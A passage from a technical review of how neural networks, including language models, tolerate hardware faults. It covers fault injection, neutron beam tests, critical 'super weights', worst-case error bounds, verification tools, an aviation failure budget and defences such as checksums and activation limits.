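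On ResNet8, they could check their estimates against all 9.4 million faults in a reference set. Their method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. The estimates were within one percentage point of the true shares. But this accuracy depends on sensible settings. Of the 88 combinations of two settings they tried, 28 missed the target for at least one layer and bit position. For larger networks, there is no complete reference set for checking for such misses. A margin of one point is also wide when the true share is a small fraction of a per cent, as it can be for low-order bits.

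### From vision networks to language models

Until recently, most injection studies used vision networks. In 2022, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. Flipping a single bit in an instruction's result silently corrupted the output in 2.9% of runs with 32-bit numbers and 9.3% with 16-bit numbers. Replacing the whole value with a random one did far more harm. These figures supported the view that vision networks tolerate most small faults, because the resulting errors average out or disappear in later layers.

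Language models pose a different problem because they produce an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Huang and colleagues built LLMFI to study this. They tested Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks, including science questions, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one bit in a 16-bit floating-point weight or activation, and they ran ten trials per question.

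They distinguished three stages: reading the prompt, producing the first token, and producing the rest. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 83.7% without faults. Flipping one activation bit lowered this to 79.5% if it happened during the first token and to 82.8% if it happened while the model read the prompt. Later flips made no difference, because the first token had already given the answer.

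Flipped weights did more harm than flipped activations when the models wrote programs, because a damaged weight affects every later token. The largest average drop, from 42.4% to 37.4%, came from flipped weights on a programming task. In one mathematics problem, flips at most steps left the answer unchanged, but flips at two steps made it wrong up to 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that these steps produced something the later reasoning relied on, such as a number.

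Their models consist of about 30 similar blocks of layers, and the last three or four blocks were the most sensitive. Phi answered 81.3 to 82.2% of a set of science questions correctly when one of its first 29 blocks was damaged, and 80.2 to 80.4% when one of the last three was. Later blocks can correct an error from an earlier one, but little computation remains after the final block. Within the last block, the most fragile part was the step that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. Huang and colleagues think the compression concentrates errors. But this step is also the last one in the block, so its position may matter as much as the compression.

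Bit position mattered much more than the choice of block. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit activation reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8%, while accuracy stayed above 80% for every other bit. Huang and colleagues rank number formats from most to least tolerant as integers, ordinary 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as 32-bit floating point but half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit its top exponent bit, which helps explain why it ranks last. But a 32-bit weight has twice as many bits for particles to hit, so much of the difference between these two formats may disappear in service.

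Their comparison of two Phi models needs a similar correction. They found that a model with 41.9 billion weights tolerated flipped weights better than the ordinary one with 3.8 billion. The larger model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token, so many flips hit idle weights. On the science questions, a flip during the reading of the prompt lowered its score by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the smaller model. But it has 11 times as many weights, so if particles hit every bit equally often, flips would do it about five times as much harm per hour. The small part that chooses which weights to use was highly sensitive to flips, which Huang and colleagues say agrees with *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025).

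Chai and colleagues injected faults at the instruction level into two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. They ran each model 4,000 times with between one and eight flipped bits. On average, one flip caused a crash or silent corruption in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing such a failure, eight flips would cause at least one in 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86%, of runs, so the flips don't seem to make one another much worse.

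Most failures were crashes, usually because a flip had corrupted a memory address. Software-level injection into weights and activations would miss nearly all of these crashes. Flips in low-order bits caused silent corruption in fewer than 1% of runs but crashes in about 17%. Flips in the top exponent bit again caused the most silent corruption, at rates of 23.4% for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. In one run, a flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations.

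The two studies disagree about which layers are fragile. Chai and colleagues found the highest error rate in the first layer of the larger Llama model, and several vulnerable layers near the start of GPT-2. They used smaller models, very few inputs and a stricter definition of corruption, any of which could explain the difference. An engineer can't assume that the last layers of a new model are the ones to protect.

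Both studies mostly looked at one fault at a time. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped weight bits throughout a model at rates from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. They gave competition mathematics problems to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and programming problems to a wider set of models, with ten trials per setting. They sorted the bad answers into four types:

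- Nonsense, such as endlessly repeated or malformed tokens.
- Drift from one language into another, for example from English into Chinese.
- Fluent text with faulty reasoning.
- Answers that stop too early.

At low error rates, most of the bad answers were fluent text with faulty reasoning. As the rate rose in the mathematics task, language drift and early stops appeared, and eventually nearly everything was nonsense. In the programming task, faulty reasoning dominated up to one flip per billion bits, and above that rate all the bad answers were nonsense. Wen and colleagues call all four types hallucinations, a word that usually means fluent but false statements. Faulty reasoning is the most worrying for safety, because a person or program checking the output would detect nonsense much more easily.

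An error rate per bit means little without the number of bits. A rate of one in 100,000 ruined Bacellar and colleagues' small networks. One in a billion is a far lower rate, but a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so about 112 of them flip, including about seven top exponent bits. Both kinds of network therefore fail after a fairly small number of very large errors. At the lowest rate that Wen and colleagues used, the 7-billion-weight model would have no flipped bits in about nine trials out of ten, so ten trials give almost no information about how errors at that rate affect it.

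Wen and colleagues found that the attention and feed-forward layers, which make up the main blocks of a language model, were the most sensitive parts, and that the output layer was only moderately sensitive. Chai and colleagues found the output layer to be the most fragile part in every model. The two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues used the same error rate per bit everywhere, so larger parts of the model received more flips, and the feed-forward layers alone typically hold over 60% of the weights. Chai and colleagues counted only errors that had already corrupted a part's result, and measured how often these changed the final output. The findings are compatible because an error in the output layer is more likely to do harm, while random flips in memory hit the main blocks more often.

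### Checking injection against neutron beams

Injection starts with a fault, so it can't measure how often faults happen. Suppose radiation causes one fault every 10,000 hours, and injection shows that 2% of faults silently change a decision. Wrong decisions then occur once every 500,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate would be acceptable for a failure that the FAA classes as major but not for one it classes as hazardous.

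A beam test measures the combined rate directly. Facilities such as ChipIr in England produce neutrons with a similar mixture of energies to those that cosmic rays send to the ground, at up to a billion times the natural intensity, according to ISIS, the neutron source that runs ChipIr. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level, so one hour in the beam corresponds to about 110,000 years on the ground. To get the natural error rate, they divided the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre and scaled the result to the natural intensity. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely affect the same run. An aircraft at cruising height meets hundreds of times more neutrons than a device at sea level, so an assessor has to scale the result again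 for use in flight.

The beam tests showed that injecting single-bit faults had underestimated the rate of critical errors. For YOLOv3, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that the share of critical errors was 8.66 times as high with a mixture of fault types as with single flipped bits when using 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times as high with 16-bit numbers. Only the mixture came close to the beam results. Single flips fell short because graphics processors run calculations in groups of 32, and one particle that hits the circuits controlling a group can corrupt all 32 results. The averaging argument in the previous section doesn't apply to these errors, since they have a common cause.

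The agreement between the mixture and the beam is weaker evidence than it looks because, to save time, the researchers injected faults only while the network processed images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. These images may be unusually sensitive, so the mixture might fall short on ordinary images as well. In every configuration, the beam caused more crashes than silent errors, and Chai and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models. Error-correcting memory removed many tolerable errors but did little to reduce critical ones, many of which began outside the protected memory.

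Beam tests and fault injection can also seem to disagree about whether larger models are more prone to error. ISIS's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* reports that a group led by Paolo Rech at the University of Trento tested vision transformers on Google's small Coral chips and found that errors became more likely as the models grew. Chai and colleagues found that within each model family, a fault was less likely to do visible harm in the larger language model. Both results can be true, because a larger model uses more hardware for longer and so suffers more faults, even if each one is less dangerous. The rate of errors per hour or per decision matters more to an assessor than the share of faults that do harm.

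Beam tests have their own drawbacks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so readers can't compare them with the FAA's limits per flight hour. A beam test also shows which answers were wrong but not which part of the chip was hit. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) partly addresses this by measuring a separate error rate for each type of instruction. A tester could use such rates to decide how often to inject each type of fault, instead of treating them all as equally likely.

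### Faulty machines in service

Besides radiation, manufacturing defects and wear can cause silent errors, in which a chip calculates wrongly without any warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta that silent errors caused six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training a language model. Google estimated that such errors affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

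Ma and colleagues obtained 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. They trained the same language model on each defective machine and on a healthy one, with every calculation in the same order, so any difference had to come from the defect. In one experiment, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. The worst got 2.9% of values wrong in one type of calculation, while another made fewer than one error in 100 trillion. The errors came in bursts separated by long periods without errors. On one machine, some wrong values were trillions of times too large.

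This differs greatly from the usual fault model of one random, independent flip. The effects on training were often mild. On most machines the models' overall error stayed about the same, though their weights drifted from those on the healthy machine. On some machines the error jumped during further training, sometimes ruining the model. A later study on defective hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

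Injection can reproduce some of this behaviour. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) simulated intermittent faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, and also saw sudden jumps in the error and lasting changes to the weights. These results concern training, and a finished network on a defective chip may behave differently. But the chip could make the same kinds of errors, so tests that imitate it should include bursts of faults from one source, including very large errors, as well as single random flips.

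## Critical weights and worst-case damage

As the previous section showed, a random sample of faults can measure the average harm accurately and still miss a few critical bits. A network can therefore have a high average tolerance even if losing a single weight would ruin it. Some language models contain such weights.

### One weight in seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of the language model Llama-7B to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights, including some larger than it. They measured perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) and accuracy on seven standard tests.

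| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Removing a single super weight cut a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0.5% on a test where it has to supply the last word of a passage. Yu and colleagues found one to three super weights in most of the models they examined, and never more than six.

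The super weight is in the third of Llama-7B's 32 blocks, in the same kind of compression step that Huang and colleagues found fragile in a model's last block. In one of the sums this step calculates, the super weight and the activation it multiplies are both unusually large. Their product supplies most of the total, so the averaging argument from the sixth section fails here.

The product is an enormous activation. Language models have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a value can travel through the model almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues found this activation at the same place and the same size in all later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrank the activation by 75% and made common words and punctuation more probable in the model's output. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the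 damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

To find out whether the activation accounts for the whole effect, they removed the weight but restored the activation. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering some 42% of the loss. This figure may be too high, because the reported scores on two of the seven tests match those of the undamaged model to two decimal places. That is hard to believe when perplexity was still 127 times its normal value, and it may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%. The enormous activation therefore explains some of the damage but leaves much of it unexplained.

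### What the OLMo experiments add

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in each. Removing two of the 1.3 billion weights in OLMo-1B, an open model, raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Its accuracy on a science test, where most questions had four answer choices, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to chance.

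The larger OLMo-7B had a similar rise in perplexity, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A multiple-choice score like this can miss severe damage because the test only requires the model to rank the given answers, which a model can sometimes still do when the text it generates has become useless.

Yu and colleagues located super weights with a single prompt, so the positions might have depended on that prompt. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest activation spikes for every passage. The next most frequent position did so for only 63% of the passages. This is good evidence that the spikes come from the trained model rather than particular inputs.

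They also removed the two largest weights from each of five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but this experiment can't establish that, because the 7,000 harmless removals from Llama-7B had already shown that size alone does not make a weight critical. A search for activation spikes might still find super weights in those five models.

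In another experiment, Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of the OLMo models, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and accuracy fell to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. The large weights had changed by about 8% on average, so a model can fail without losing any weight completely. Most of the large weights were not known super weights, since only two have been published for OLMo-1B.

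Importance is also concentrated in a few of a model's larger parts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that in many open mixture-of-experts models, which switch between sub-networks called experts, a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

### Random and chosen damage

Super weights add little to the risk from random faults. If radiation flipped one random bit of Llama-7B's memory every hour, it would hit the super weight about once in 800,000 years. But an attacker chooses which bits to flip, and chosen flips do far more harm than random ones.

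Zhang and colleagues, whose checks on ACAS Xu networks appeared in the first section, also tested six small networks that classify handwritten digits. They stored each weight and bias in 8 bits and determined, for each of 20 images, whether flipping any single one of these bits could change the network's answer.

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Provably harmless, on average | Images that no flip affects | Images that some flip affects |
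|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 units | 8,280 | 99.7% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 of 30 units | 26,620 | 99.9% | 11 | 9 |
| 3 of 50 units | 47,360 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 units | 8,500 | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 of 30 units | 28,480 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 50 units | 52,460 | 99.9% | 0 | 20 |

In the last network, a random flip has at most about one chance in a thousand of hitting a weight or bias that could change the answer, but a well-chosen flip changes the answer for every image. The network with three layers of 50 units has the same average to one decimal place, but no single flip changes any of its 20 answers.

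Larger vision networks also have critical weights. *SANAI* (2026) scored every weight of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by how much damage attacking that weight could do, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1% of weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes random hardware faults from deliberate ones, and cites an attack that lowered accuracy by up to 99%. Assessors should make the same distinction, because a failure rate measured with random bit flips doesn't put an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do.

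### A bound on the output error

A worst-case bound covers every fault up to a given size, whether chance or an attacker caused it. If a fault changes one weight by δ, and that weight multiplies an activation a, the sum in the receiving unit changes by δ·a. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values, so the unit's activation changes by at most |δ·a|.

The unit passes its error to the next layer through its outgoing weights. If the error is e, the errors it causes there add up to at most e times the sum of those weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. Let the gain g of a layer be the largest such sum for any unit that feeds it. However the errors are spread across the units, the layer can multiply their total by at most g. Repeating this step for every later layer gives

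total change in the outputs ≤ |δ·a| × g₁ × g₂ × … × g_m

where g₁ to g_m are the gains of the m layers after the fault. If this limit is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores, the fault can't change the chosen class.

In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's four-unit network from the first section, for example, the inputs 2 and 1 produce scores of 6 and −12, a gap of 18. Suppose a fault raises the weight between the first input and the first hidden unit from 1 to 1.5.

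1. The initial error is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The first hidden unit has outgoing weights of 1 and −1, and the second has 3 and 2, so the next layer's gain is 5.
3. In the second hidden layer, one unit has outgoing weights of 1 and −2, and the other has a single one of −1, so the output layer's gain is 3.
4. The outputs can change by at most 1 × 5 × 3 = 15 in total.

Since 15 is less than 18, the network must still choose the first class for this input. The scores become 7 and −14, a total change of 3, so the bound is five times the actual change. To cover a range of inputs, an engineer needs the largest value of a and the smallest gap over that range.

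Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, prove a closely related bound for faults that change every weight in a layer by up to ε. All the layer's inputs then contribute to the error, so their sum replaces *a*. Tsai and colleagues also extend the bound to networks in which several or all layers are faulty.

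### How many units can fail in each layer

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, use the same reasoning to work out how many units a network can lose. They start with a network whose output is always within ε′ of the right value, in an application that tolerates a larger error ε. Damage can therefore add an error of up to ε − ε′. A network with the fewest units that can guarantee an error within ε loses that guarantee if any unit fails.

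With one hidden layer, losing a unit whose activation is at most 1 changes the output by no more than the unit's outgoing weight. If w is the largest of these weights, the network can lose any set of up to (ε − ε′)/w units.

With two hidden layers, where f₁ and f₂ units fail, the condition becomes

C × w_out × [f₂ + f₁ × K × (N₂ − f₂) × w₂] < ε − ε′

C is the largest error a failed unit can pass on, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. N₂ is the number of units in the second layer, w₂ is the largest weight entering that layer, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. The second layer's gain is at most K × (N₂ − f₂) × w₂. Each further layer adds another factor of this kind.

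Suppose that C and K are 1, the second layer has 50 units, w₂ is 0.1, w_out is 0.01, and the allowance is 0.065. The network can then tolerate six failures in the second layer. It can tolerate only one in the first layer, plus one in the second, because the second layer may multiply an error from the first by almost five. Whether the network is safe therefore depends on which layers the failed units are in, as well as how many there are.

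The condition holds for any choice of failed units, so unlike the voting calculation in the third section, it doesn't require failures to be independent. Someone still has to justify f₁ and f₂, and C must be finite. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network tolerates even one failed unit if that unit can send an unlimited value. ReLU has no upper limit, and a flipped exponent bit can produce a number near 10³⁸, so the guarantee is useless unless the device enforces a much lower limit.

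### Why the bounds loosen with depth

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that their bound is tight, meaning that errors can reach it in the worst case. This happens only when every weight the errors pass through is as large as the largest, all the errors push in the same direction, and every unit is on the steepest part of its activation function. Few trained networks come close to meeting these conditions, so the bound usually overestimates the error, and the overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

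Suppose every layer has 50 units, every weight is 0.2 or −0.2, and every unit starts with an error of the same size. The bound then grows by a factor of 50 × 0.2 = 10 per layer. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error grows by a factor of only √50 × 0.2, or about 1.4, per layer. After five layers, the bound has grown by a factor of 100,000 and the typical error by a factor of about 6. ReLU reduces the typical error further by blocking errors in inactive units.

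Replacing the bound with exhaustive tests is impractical. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) point out that a chip with 150 units can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways. They spent two months testing a network with 48 hidden units on 60,000 images, covering every combination of up to five lost units.

When every combination of failures, up to a certain number, was tested in small ReLU networks with random weights, the most harmful failures did about 100 times as much damage on the worst input as on an average one. A tighter calculation would therefore not close the whole gap between a worst-case bound and the damage usually seen.

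El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a less pessimistic formula that uses the average size of the weights instead of the largest. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured errors stayed below its predictions. They present it as a proven limit on the average damage, but it can be too low for a network with several layers. If the units that receive the largest errors also have the largest outgoing weights, the true average exceeds the product of the separate averages. The formula is useful for comparing designs but doesn't guarantee safety.

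### Verifying a network whose weights can change

A verifier can get tighter results by analysing the particular network. One approach represents each weight that may change as a range of values. In the worked example from the fourth section, the activation h1 lies between 0 and 2. If its outgoing weight can be anything from 1 to 1.5, their product lies between 0 and 3, and the interval bound on the output rises from 4 to 5, although the true maximum is 3. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends the tighter CROWN method to networks whose weights and biases are all ranges.

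Exact answers are harder to obtain. With fixed weights, the problem is linear once the verifier knows which units are active, but when the weights can vary too, the network multiplies one unknown by another. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether such a network can reach an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most experts believe this is harder than ordinary verification, which is NP-complete.

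The result holds even for networks without ReLU, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, and even when each weight can vary only slightly. It matters most for analogue chips, where every weight may be slightly off at once. The problem stays in this class even if the chips are made more precise. Wurm's proof uses some weights in two places, and it doesn't settle how hard the problem is when only one weight can vary.

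Bit flips are easier to handle because they can change a stored integer to only a limited number of values. Zhang and colleagues used this fact to build BFAVerifier, which checks one weight or bias at a time and works in two stages.

1. It finds ranges that contain every value the allowed flips can produce, and calculates bounds on the outputs for each range. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1 can become 7, −2, −3 or −5. The tool treats positive and negative values separately, because a range that includes both gives looser bounds. If it can't prove a range safe, it splits the range in half and tries again.
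2. It gives any remaining weights and biases to an exact solver, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible altered value. The solver either proves that none of these changes is harmful or finds one that is.

The first stage took about 15 hours for a large set of 8-bit networks, compared with 488 hours for a method that checks each altered value separately. The two stages together are sound and complete for ReLU networks.

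The largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full has five hidden layers of 100 units, with 129,900 weights and biases. Zhang and colleagues ran 360 checks on its 4-bit and 8-bit versions, allowing up to four flipped bits in any one weight or bias and, in some checks, small changes to the image. The tool proved that the network's answer stayed the same in 296 checks and found a harmful flip in 10. The other 54 reached the one-hour time limit.

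Checks on unaltered images ended in a proof much more often, in 239 of 240 cases across this network and a similar one with three hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues infer that larger networks are more resistant to flips, but size may not be the cause, because they trained the small networks with low-precision weights and converted the large ones to low precision after training.

They also ran the first stage on networks with up to 6 million weights and biases, but for these they tested only 100 random weights and up to 100 biases in each layer. The proofs for these networks therefore cover only the sampled weights and biases.

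Even a complete check with BFAVerifier covers damage to only one weight or bias at a time. It does not cover damage to two at once, and an ACAS Xu network has about 88 million possible pairs. The check also assumes that each layer's shared scaling factor is intact. Zhang and colleagues have not tried BFAVerifier on networks with floating-point weights because they expect that attackers can almost always break them.

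Llama-7B is more than 50,000 times larger than the largest network BFAVerifier has checked in full. Engineers can find super weights in a model that large by experiment, but experiments can't prove that they have found them all. For smaller networks, BFAVerifier lists every weight and bias that it could not prove safe, so engineers can protect those instead of the whole memory.

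## What damage tolerance adds to a safety argument

A safety argument links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Damage tolerance belongs in the part of it that deals with hardware faults. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, drafted this part for image classifiers. For each type of fault they calculate

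risk = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

and add up the results. Fault injection can supply the terms in square brackets. An engineer also needs to know how often faults happen and what a wrong output does to the vehicle.

### A failure budget for flipped weights

Suppose an aircraft carries a network with ten million 8-bit weights, or 80 million bits. How often particles flip those bits depends on the memory and the altitude. Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, put a chip in the ChipIr neutron beam and found that each bit of its data memory has an effective target area of 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁵ square centimetres. At sea level, 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, which gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ upsets per bit per hour. The neutron rate is about 500 times higher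 on a high-latitude flight at 40,000 feet, which gives about 8 × 10⁻¹² upsets per bit per hour. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) cites an average of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² for the memories of several computers, which lies between the sea-level and flight rates.

| | Beam-tested chip, sea level | Average of several computers | Beam-tested chip, 40,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsets per bit per hour | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 7.9 × 10⁻¹² |
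| Upsets per hour in 80 million bits | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Harmful upsets per hour if 99.9% are harmless | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Multiple of a 10⁻⁹ limit | 1.3 | 120 | 630 |

Even with 99.9% of faults masked, the network in flight exceeds the limit by a factor of 630. To meet it, defences would have to handle all but one in every 630 harmful upsets.

The 99.9% figure can overstate how many flips are harmless, because a flipped weight stays wrong until the device reloads it. Suppose every flip changes the answer on one input in 1,000. Testing random flips on random inputs would then show that 99.9% of faults are masked. But a network that processes ten varied images a second would give its first wrong answer after 100 seconds on average, so nearly every flip would eventually do harm. The budget should use the share of flips that are harmless for every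 input the network meets before the next reload.

A harmful upset also need not cause a catastrophe. If one in 100 does, the rate of catastrophes in flight falls to 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still about six times the limit. Justifying the "one in 100" takes an analysis of the whole aircraft. Later images may correct a mistake on a single image, but a flipped bit in a weight can cause the same mistake in image after image. A low probability might not be enough if one flipped bit could cause a catastrophe, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause one.

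The table also assumes that bits flip independently, that the memory has no protection, and that only weights matter. Leaving out the rest of the chip can make the estimate far too low. Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet-50, an image classifier with 8-bit weights, on reprogrammable circuits in the beam. Of 5,985 runs, 2,932 produced corrupted outputs, but only 46 of these changed the chosen class. Another 89 runs crashed. At 40,000 feet, these results scale to one wrong class every 186,000 hours, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and about twice as many crashes. The wrong-class rate is more than eight times the estimate from the weights alone. The chip also stores the layout of its circuits in memory, and a flip there can alter the calculation. The researchers had switched off the automatic repair of that memory, so a protected system should fail less often.

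### What the defences catch and miss

| Defence | What it deals with | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit per stored word; usually detects two | Larger errors in a word, and errors outside the memory | Extra memory, chip area and energy |
| Checksums | Large errors in matrix multiplication | Small errors, and errors in other operations | Extra arithmetic and memory traffic |
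| Limits on activations | Values far above the normal range | Wrong values within the range | A comparison for each activation |
| Repeated computation | Temporary errors in one of the runs | Faults that affect every run | Up to a full extra run |
| Training with faults | Faults similar to those in training | Other faults; it detects nothing | Longer training, and new evidence for the new weights |
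| Periodic reloading | Flipped bits that have built up in memory | Harm before the next reload, and permanent defects | A protected clean copy, and time to load it |

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word, typically eight for every 64 bits of data. It works badly if one particle flips several bits in the same word, a danger that *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) also raises. In tests by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, roughly one strike in twenty on the configuration memory flipped several cells, but none put two errors in the same protected block because the chip keeps each block's bits physically apart. Bacellar and colleagues point out that small devices may not have the energy or chip area for this protection. The beam tests in the seventh section also showed that many critical errors begin outside protected memory.

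Checksums can catch errors in the arithmetic. Suppose a layer receives activations 2 and 3, with weights 1 and 4 from the first and 5 and 2 from the second. The outputs are 2·1 + 3·5 = 17 and 2·4 + 3·2 = 14, which add up to 31. Adding each activation's weights first gives 5 and 7, and 2·5 + 3·7 is also 31. If a fault in the arithmetic changes an output, the two totals differ.

But if the stored weight 5 has already become 1, the outputs are 5 and 14. The weights now add to 5 and 3, and both totals are 19, so the check passes. To catch a corrupted weight, the device needs sums it calculated and stored while the weights were intact.

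Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance. The classical formula for this tolerance fails for long sums in bfloat16. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications and chose a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none in 600 trials with flips in the lowest fraction bits, though these flips usually do little harm.

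At this false-alarm rate, a network that needs 200 such multiplications per image would raise a false alarm about every 5,000 images, or every eight minutes at ten images a second. The system could repeat the multiplication after each alarm, but it couldn't make an emergency stop each time.

Khosla used one type of graphics processor and flipped bits in finished results. Checksums did worse on real defective machines. Ma and colleagues found that checksums raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 machines described in the seventh section. The errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance, or may have arisen outside matrix multiplication. Checking may also have changed the load on the chip enough to make errors rarer.

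The overhead varies with the design. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, cover a whole attention calculation with one check, which adds 5.3% to the chip area and less than 1.9% to the energy. *Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems Against Hardware Errors* (2023) cites checksums that caught 99% of bit flips, with 10% false alarms and up to 26% overhead. Huang and colleagues protected only the layers they had found fragile, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work, and recovered 80 to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. A simpler check compares each result with a mathematical upper limit on its size. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this check detects faults in ordinary layers about as well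 as checksums do, with much less overhead, but checksums remain better for the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses the experts.

Limits on activations are meant to catch the enormous values that flipped exponent bits produce. Geissler and colleagues recorded the maximum activation in each layer while three image classifiers processed training images, then checked for anything larger during tests. At least 98.9% of the single faults that silently changed the predicted class pushed an activation above its layer's maximum. Ten flips in the sign or exponent bits of the weights made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half the images they had got right. Setting activations above the maximum to zero cut that share to about 1%, and worked better than reducing them to the maximum.

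They also checked whether the remaining errors were more dangerous. On images from traffic cameras, they counted an error as critical if it made the road user seem less vulnerable, such as classifying a pedestrian as background. The share of critical errors stayed about the same or fell.

These networks used 32-bit floating-point weights. An 8-bit weight can't become enormous, so the same improvement can't be applied directly to the budget above. Losing a super weight makes an activation too small, which an upper limit can't detect. But the limit provides the finite maximum error that the worst-case bounds in the previous section require.

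Repeating a computation can add little delay if the system repeats only the critical part. Huang and colleagues had a language model generate its first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy and increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context that both attempts used. A flipped weight can also go undetected because it can produce the same wrong answer twice. In training, Altenbernd and Wiesner found that repeating the latest step whenever their detector flagged a suspicious update largely prevented the damage. Running a complete second copy of the network protects against more faults, but *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) says that combining copies with checksums takes too many resources to be practical.

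Training can also make a network less sensitive to faults. The developer can corrupt weights at random during training, or use a method such as sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights that keep the network's error low even after the worst small change to them. C4DT's *Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* describes a penalty that encourages tolerance of failed units without injecting faults. A flipped exponent bit can change a weight far more than a small change does, so a network that passes tests with small changes still needs tests with real bit flips.

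### Faults that stay hidden

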